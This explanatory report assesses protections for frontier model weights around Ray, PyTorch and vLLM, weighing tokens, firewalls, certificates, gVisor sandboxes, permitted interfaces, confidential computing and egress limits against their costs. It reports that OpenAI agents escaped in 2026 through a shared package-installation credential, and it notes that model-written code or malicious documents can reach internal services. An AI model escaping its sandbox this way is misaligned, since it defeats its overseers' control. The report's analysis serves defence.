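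Both companies appear to be preparing for stronger attackers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, The Next Web, 2026) describes their efforts against foreign spies, including OpenAI's reported hiring from the CIA. Such experience is one difference between the security levels. RAND wants at least one person on the security team at SL3 to have worked directly on attacks by capable states, and at least ten at SL4, in a team of about 100.

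A company can hire ten people much faster than it can meet the other SL4 requirements, which include putting hardware limits on its data connections, moving its weights into protected systems, and securing or replacing the framework that trains its models. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the same assessments, warns that stronger security could cost the companies heavily. RAND expects the same at SL4, where it wants the security team to be able to veto a product or network change even when the business needs it.

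## What protections can be put around these tools, and at what cost?

The easiest protections to add, such as a password on Ray or a firewall around the cluster, mostly keep out people who aren't supposed to use the cluster. Stopping someone with a cluster account usually takes tighter control of the weights themselves, which restricts researchers more. Developers have published few measurements of how much these protections slow things down.

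### Ray's token

Since version 2.52.0, released in November 2025, operators can make Ray require a token, a secret string that the whole cluster shares. Every program that contacts the cluster sends the token with each request, and Ray compares it with the one the cluster started with. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), a post on Anyscale's blog, explains that the check covers traffic between Ray's own components as well as requests to the dashboard. It skips some communication within a single machine, which the developers consider trusted.

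The token keeps out anyone on the network who doesn't have it. It also blocks the browser attack that CISA listed in August 2026, because a malicious web page can't read or guess the token (Saglam 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*).

Saglam initially posted that the check would ship "as an opt-out", but Anyscale released it switched off. The developers have since planned to change the default in two steps. According to Ray's token guide, version 2.59 creates and uses a token automatically when a script starts a new cluster on the developer's own machine. An operator who starts a larger cluster by hand gets the check only if a token already exists. Otherwise, Ray prints a warning and starts the cluster without the check.

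Version 2.61 turns the token check on by default. According to Ray's guide for that version, the same command refuses to start without a token, and an operator who wants an open cluster has to turn the check off on every node and every client. But many users are slow to upgrade. The download tracker pepy.tech's *ray* page lists 2.59.0, from 2 October 2026, as the latest release, yet more than half of the downloads it counted over three months were of versions 2.53 to 2.58, which have the check but leave it off. This is only a rough guide to what people run, because some of those downloads came before 2.59 existed and the count includes automated tests.

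The token does not encrypt anything, so unless the operator adds encryption, it crosses the network as readable text that an eavesdropper can copy and use. Ray also stores it in an ordinary file in the user's home folder, where a colleague on a shared machine may be able to read it if the owner has set the file's permissions carelessly. The token never expires, so an engineer who moves to another team still has a working one until somebody restarts the cluster with a new token.

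Because everyone has the same token, it can't show which researcher sent a job, so it does little against insiders with cluster accounts. Coverage also depends on Ray's developers remembering to add the token check by hand to each new web service they write, according to Ray's *Token Authentication*, a description of the design.

Checking a token takes almost no computing time because it only compares two short strings, but it adds administrative work. Every node, every researcher's computer and, by default, the monitoring software needs the same token, and a node without it cannot join. From version 2.61, Ray's own launcher for rented machines will copy the token automatically, but operators who start nodes by hand have to distribute it before they upgrade, or their clusters will stop working.

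### Separate permissions for each user

A less publicised feature offers more protection against insiders. Since version 2.55.0, Ray has been able to use Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters, to check whether a user is allowed access. In Ray's guide to this setup, an administrator gives each user a separate identity and permission to use one named Ray cluster. The administrator can withdraw the permission later, but this can take up to five minutes to take effect because Ray caches recent approvals.

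The hypothetical laboratory could run its frontier work on a separate Ray cluster and admit only the 30 people who need the weights. The other 270 users would keep access to the remaining clusters. This is the closest thing Ray has to authorization, but the permission covers a whole cluster, and anyone admitted can run any code there. All of the cluster's containers also share one Kubernetes account, so a storage system that identifies jobs by that account would record the same name for every job.

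On Ray's security page, the developers still advise isolating the network as well.

### Safer model files

The safetensors format starts each file with a short header that lists the name, shape and position of every block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. Unlike a pickle file, a safetensors file contains no instructions for the loading program to follow.

Using safetensors instead of pickle mainly helps against an insider, or an intruder with an insider's account, who can write to shared storage but has few other privileges. With pickle, such a person could alter a checkpoint so that the next job to load it runs their code with that job's privileges. Safetensors prevents this attack, but it doesn't stop anyone who can read the file from copying it, or reveal that someone has changed the numbers in it.

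To detect changes to a checkpoint, a laboratory can record its cryptographic fingerprint when one job saves it and check that the fingerprint still matches when another job loads it. The fingerprint has to be stored where people with access to the checkpoint can't edit it. If one processor core can fingerprint two gigabytes a second, checking K2-Horizon's 758 gigabytes would take a little over six minutes, or less than half a minute with 16 cores. The delay would be acceptable even for a laboratory that restarts a run a hundred times.

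Safetensors is somewhat inconvenient for researchers. It stores only blocks of numbers, so they have to save other parts of a training job, such as its settings and its place in the data, separately. Most frameworks also save temporary files, which the laboratory has to protect in some other way. vLLM's developers advise setting permissions on its cache folders so that only vLLM's own account can read or write them.

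### Firewalls and separate segments

vLLM's security guide recommends adding a firewall to the isolated network. The firewall should block all incoming connections except those to the port that customers use and those from trusted machines to the ports for internal traffic. This works even though PyTorch's TCPStore listens on every network interface, because the firewall discards messages from untrusted machines before they reach it.

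Firewalls generally filter connections by address and port. They can keep out a sales laptop, but not a researcher whose machine is on the allowed list or an intruder who has taken over that machine. The remaining risk depends on how many machines are inside the boundary. Saglam describes every machine within Ray's boundary as "in effect, authorized to submit work", and recommends drawing the boundary as tightly as the work allows.

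The port that customers use needs more than a firewall. Even when vLLM requires a key on that port, someone without the key may still be able to query the model, pause it or change its weights. vLLM's developers recommend a gateway, a separate program that receives all requests first and passes on only those for approved functions.

Isolating a network segment protects less when credentials spread between the machines inside it. When vLLM runs across a Ray cluster, it copies most of the settings from its first process to all the others, including any storage keys. An operator who gives a key only to the front server might not realise that every worker now has it. vLLM's developers regard this as consistent with Ray's design, in which access to a cluster already means control of every node. They let operators list settings to leave out, and suggest keeping keys in a separate secrets manager.

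AI agents are a newer problem for firewalls. vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that lets a model write Python code and run it in a container, a lightweight package that separates a program from others on the machine. The container has network access by default. vLLM's developers warn that code written by the model may reach internal services, including PyTorch's, and that a malicious document could influence what the model writes. A firewall at the edge of the segment won't block these connections, because they start inside it.

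Filtering traffic at the edge of a segment slows work only slightly, since the nodes exchange most of their data within the segment. Splitting up the hardware can slow work more. Suppose ten teams share 1,000 GPUs. A team that needs 300 for a weekend can borrow whatever the others aren't using. If the laboratory gives each team a separate cluster of 100, somebody has to move machines between segments before a team can borrow them, and some GPUs will probably sit idle while another team waits.

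### Encrypted links and identities for machines

A laboratory can give each machine a certificate, a digital identity document signed by a central authority that the laboratory runs. With mutual TLS, two machines exchange certificates when they connect and encrypt everything they send afterwards. This keeps out machines without a certificate and prevents eavesdroppers from reading the weights or a Ray token as they cross the network.

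Ray supports optional TLS authentication, and its *TLS Authentication* guide explains how to set it up on Kubernetes. Each container creates its own key and certificate when it starts. The example configuration also stores the certificate authority's private key inside the cluster, which the developers say is suitable only for demonstrations. Anyone who copied that key could make a valid certificate for their own machine.

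Certificates don't always identify a particular machine. Dask, another tool for spreading Python work across a cluster, checks that a certificate comes from the right authority but not that it belongs to the address being contacted. Its developers think this should be fine for organisations with an internal authority. In the earlier two-node job, a check like Dask's would reject a machine without a certificate from that authority, but another certified machine could still answer in place of rank 5.

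Machine certificates help only a little against insiders. They let a laboratory trace a request to a machine, but if 12 researchers share that machine, the certificate doesn't identify which of them sent the request.

PyTorch's distributed package has no built-in encryption, so the operator has to add it separately. vLLM's guide mentions two ways to do this. A small companion program can run beside each process and encrypt its connections, or the machines can use IPsec, which encrypts traffic at the network level. Both are much easier to apply to PyTorch's coordination messages than to the gradients and weights, which network cards often read straight from GPU memory. A laboratory could authenticate and encrypt TCPStore's traffic with little overhead and rely on the network segment to protect the rest.

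Ray's developers found that encryption slows small workloads a lot and large ones relatively less, but they give no percentages. Dask's developers say encryption is fast on recent processors but may add noticeable overhead when a job sends very large amounts of data over very fast links. Training a frontier model fits that description. For storage, the vendor NetApp reports that some newer network cards can take over much of the encryption work from the main processor. Laboratories could therefore probably encrypt their checkpoint traffic with less overhead than their gradient traffic.

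No one seems to have published measurements of encrypted traffic on a current training cluster with thousands of GPUs. The 13% to 18% slowdowns that Naser and colleagues found are from 2020 and from much slower networks. A developer deciding whether to encrypt everything would have to run its own tests.

### Isolated jobs

An ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other program on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape the container. Google's gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the contained program's requests. The contained program therefore has far less direct contact with the machine's own kernel.

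*Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray* (Moritz, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes an experimental feature in Ray 2.58 that runs code in gVisor sandboxes on a Ray cluster. The developers built it mainly for training AI agents, which involves running large amounts of model-written code. By default, a sandbox has no network access outside itself, so an agent inside cannot reach an open Ray dashboard or a PyTorch process.

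That default is probably the feature's most valuable protection. It is probably also the one developers are most likely to turn off, because agents often need to install software packages or call outside services. Moritz and colleagues offer one setting that gives the sandbox internet access and another that shares the machine's own network. The OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 got out through a service meant for installing packages, so even a limited connection needs careful checking.

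Sandboxes start quickly. Ray's guide to the feature gives a start-up time of tens of milliseconds, and Moritz and colleagues report creating 100,000 sandboxes in 20 seconds across thousands of nodes. Compatibility is a bigger problem, because gVisor doesn't reproduce every detail of the normal kernel. According to the gVisor (2026) project's website, engineers at the Chinese company Tencent ran 74,379 paired tests, each with and without gVisor, and have had to analyse thousands of cases in which the software behaved differently.

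The sandboxes can't yet protect most training because they don't support GPUs. Moritz and colleagues plan to add that support and to recommend settings for models that may actively try to escape. Sandboxing contains an agent if its developer has put it in a sandbox, but it doesn't stop a dishonest researcher, because anyone who can submit ordinary Ray jobs can run code outside one.

### Permitted interfaces

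A company can keep some valuable secrets offline. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) gives cryptocurrency savings and the master keys behind website certificates as examples. Model weights are harder to protect because they are useful only on machines that people can reach. A permitted interface lets people use the model without giving them the file that contains the weights.

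A text-only interface is too restrictive for many researchers. They may want to fine-tune the model or train it further on their own data, which normally requires a full copy of the weights.

Tinker, a service that the American company Thinking Machines launched in 2025, lets researchers do this without one. They write a training program on an ordinary computer and call functions that run on the company's GPUs. One function calculates gradients from a batch of examples, another applies them, and others generate text or save progress. The researchers choose the data and control each step. Tinker trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. Customers can download the adapter, but it is of little use without the original model.

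A frontier laboratory could offer its own staff an interface similar to Tinker. Tinker is evidence that such an interface is practical, but weaker evidence that it is secure, because it launched with open-weight models that customers could already download elsewhere. A laboratory would also have to prevent anyone from reconstructing the original weights through repeated calls to the interface.

This kind of interface protects against most insiders, including many who work on the model every day. The main exceptions are the engineers who maintain the interface and those who run the original training job. It gives researchers less flexibility, especially those who study a model's internal workings. They could send their analysis code to run beside the weights and receive only the results, but someone would have to check that the results didn't contain the weights.

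### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside protected hardware. OpenAI described three ways this technique could help once it extends to GPUs. A GPU could prove that it is genuine, model weights could stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, and a developer could encrypt the weights so that only particular GPUs could decrypt them.

This would mainly stop people who control the equipment but have no right to the weights, such as a cloud provider's engineers or a data-centre technician. An intruder who took over the storage system would get only an encrypted file.

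Confidential computing doesn't fix the design of an open tool. The hardware can confirm that a machine is running the expected version of Ray, but that version may still accept jobs from strangers. If Ray runs inside the protected environment, a stranger's job can read the decrypted weights just as a researcher's can. An insider whose job has permission to use the weights can read them too.

OpenAI called the technology "still nascent" in May 2024 and warned of past flaws in similar protections for ordinary processors. The best available measurement for training is still from Lee and colleagues, who found that steps took more than eight times as long on average. Newer chips may do much better, but there seems to be no public test on a frontier-scale training cluster.

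### How much time does an egress limit buy?

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected system. The time a thief needs to steal a file is its size in bits (eight times its size in bytes) divided by the connection speed. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which takes 1,600 seconds at ten billion bits a second.

| What the thief copies | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
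| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights, 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter of the size | 7 minutes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Code and research notes, 50 megabytes | Less than a second | Less than a second | 7 minutes |

At the first two speeds, a thief could copy the weights overnight. At one megabit a second, the security team has months to notice the theft, and the weights may have lost much of their value by the time the thief has them all. Compressing the weights shortens that time considerably. The limit also has to apply to total outgoing traffic, since a thief with 100 separately limited connections could copy the full file in less than two days.

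The limit slows outsiders, insiders and AI agents equally. An insider can get around it by carrying a drive out of the building, so the site also needs rules about storage devices.

RAND's experts may have disagreed about such limits partly because they were thinking about different systems. A research cluster mainly sends out charts, logs and short answers, so a low limit might inconvenience few people. A public chatbot sending 50 tokens a second to each of a million people, at about four bytes per token, would need a limit of at least 1.6 gigabits a second for legitimate text. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy two terabytes in under three hours.

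A company could reduce this problem by dividing the service among many small systems, each with its own copy of the weights and its own low limit, but it would then have more copies to guard. Research clusters have exceptions too. For example, the K2 Team copied K2-Horizon's checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. A laboratory that backs up its checkpoints this way would need to bring the backup inside the protected system or approve a fast connection to it, which a thief might also try to use.

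When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced that it had begun to limit the bandwidth of traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights. It described these controls as preliminary. It did not publish the limit, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for its models.

### OpenAI's research systems in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (5 June 2024) is the fullest account by a leading laboratory. It describes the systems of that time, before the changes OpenAI made after its agents escaped in 2026.

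OpenAI ran its research on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes to control what each job could do. Jobs could connect only to approved internet addresses. Some riskier tasks ran in the gVisor sandbox. The company kept passwords and keys in a separate service that released them only to authorised people and programs.

OpenAI staff requested access to sensitive systems through an internal service called AccessManager. More than one person had to approve access to storage that held weights, and the permission expired after a set time unless someone renewed it. The time limit addresses a common weakness in access lists, which tend to grow because nobody removes people who no longer need access. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions than people might otherwise request, and humans checked the suggestions.

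OpenAI said its own staff and an outside firm had tested the defences by attacking them, but did not publish the results. It withheld details of how it detected intruders, which is reasonable, and gave no figures for the cost or the number of people with access. It also acknowledged that research sometimes required exceptions to the rules, with other protections to compensate.

The account covers almost every measure around the tools but does not mention PyTorch or Ray. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one job could send instructions to another, or whether OpenAI relied on Kubernetes to prevent that.

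The 2026 escape showed how this kind of design can fail. The agents got out through Artifactory. Many jobs shared one credential for it, even though a central principle of the 2024 design was to give each user and program only the access it needed. A list of approved connections is only as safe as the services on it, so somebody has to keep checking those services as researchers' needs change.

### Fix the tool or its surroundings?

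The table applies each measure alone to the hypothetical laboratory's flat network, where Ray is open and its jobs can read the weights. It shows whether someone could still use Ray to copy the weights, assuming nobody steals a colleague's credentials.

| Measure | 2,700 people without cluster accounts | 270 users who don't need the weights | 30 users who do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared Ray token | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
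| Separate Ray clusters and storage, with permission for each user | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Certificates for cluster users' machines | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Confidential computing, with Ray inside it | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Weights on a separate segment, behind a permitted interface | Blocked | Blocked | Mostly blocked |
| Egress limit of 1 megabit a second | Slowed to months | Slowed to months | Slowed to months |

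A frontier laboratory therefore has reason to start by securing the network around these tools. Keeping the weights in a network segment with a permitted interface protects them from nearly everyone, whichever tools researchers use outside the segment. This also works for software whose maintainers have no plans to add authentication. A laboratory can set up firewall rules in days, whereas Ray's users waited almost three years after the CVE entry appeared for a release that turned on token authentication by default. Even that release did so only for clusters on a single machine.

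The case for fixing the tool is stronger for everyone else. A start-up or university department may have no security team, and the victims of the ShadowRay attacks were mostly organisations like these. They are unlikely to build a permitted interface, but they will get a token automatically if they install a version of Ray that requires one. Anyscale's developers have to build that feature only once, whereas every operator has to set up its own firewall and keep it correctly configured.

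Large laboratories still need access checks in their tools, because a network segment can't separate the people and agents inside it. If 30 researchers and several thousand agents share a protected segment, any of them can interfere with a PyTorch job that accepts every connection. Having the scheduler give each job a password would prevent most of this interference. PyTorch has no built-in equivalent of Ray's token, so for now laboratories that want a password check have to build it themselves.
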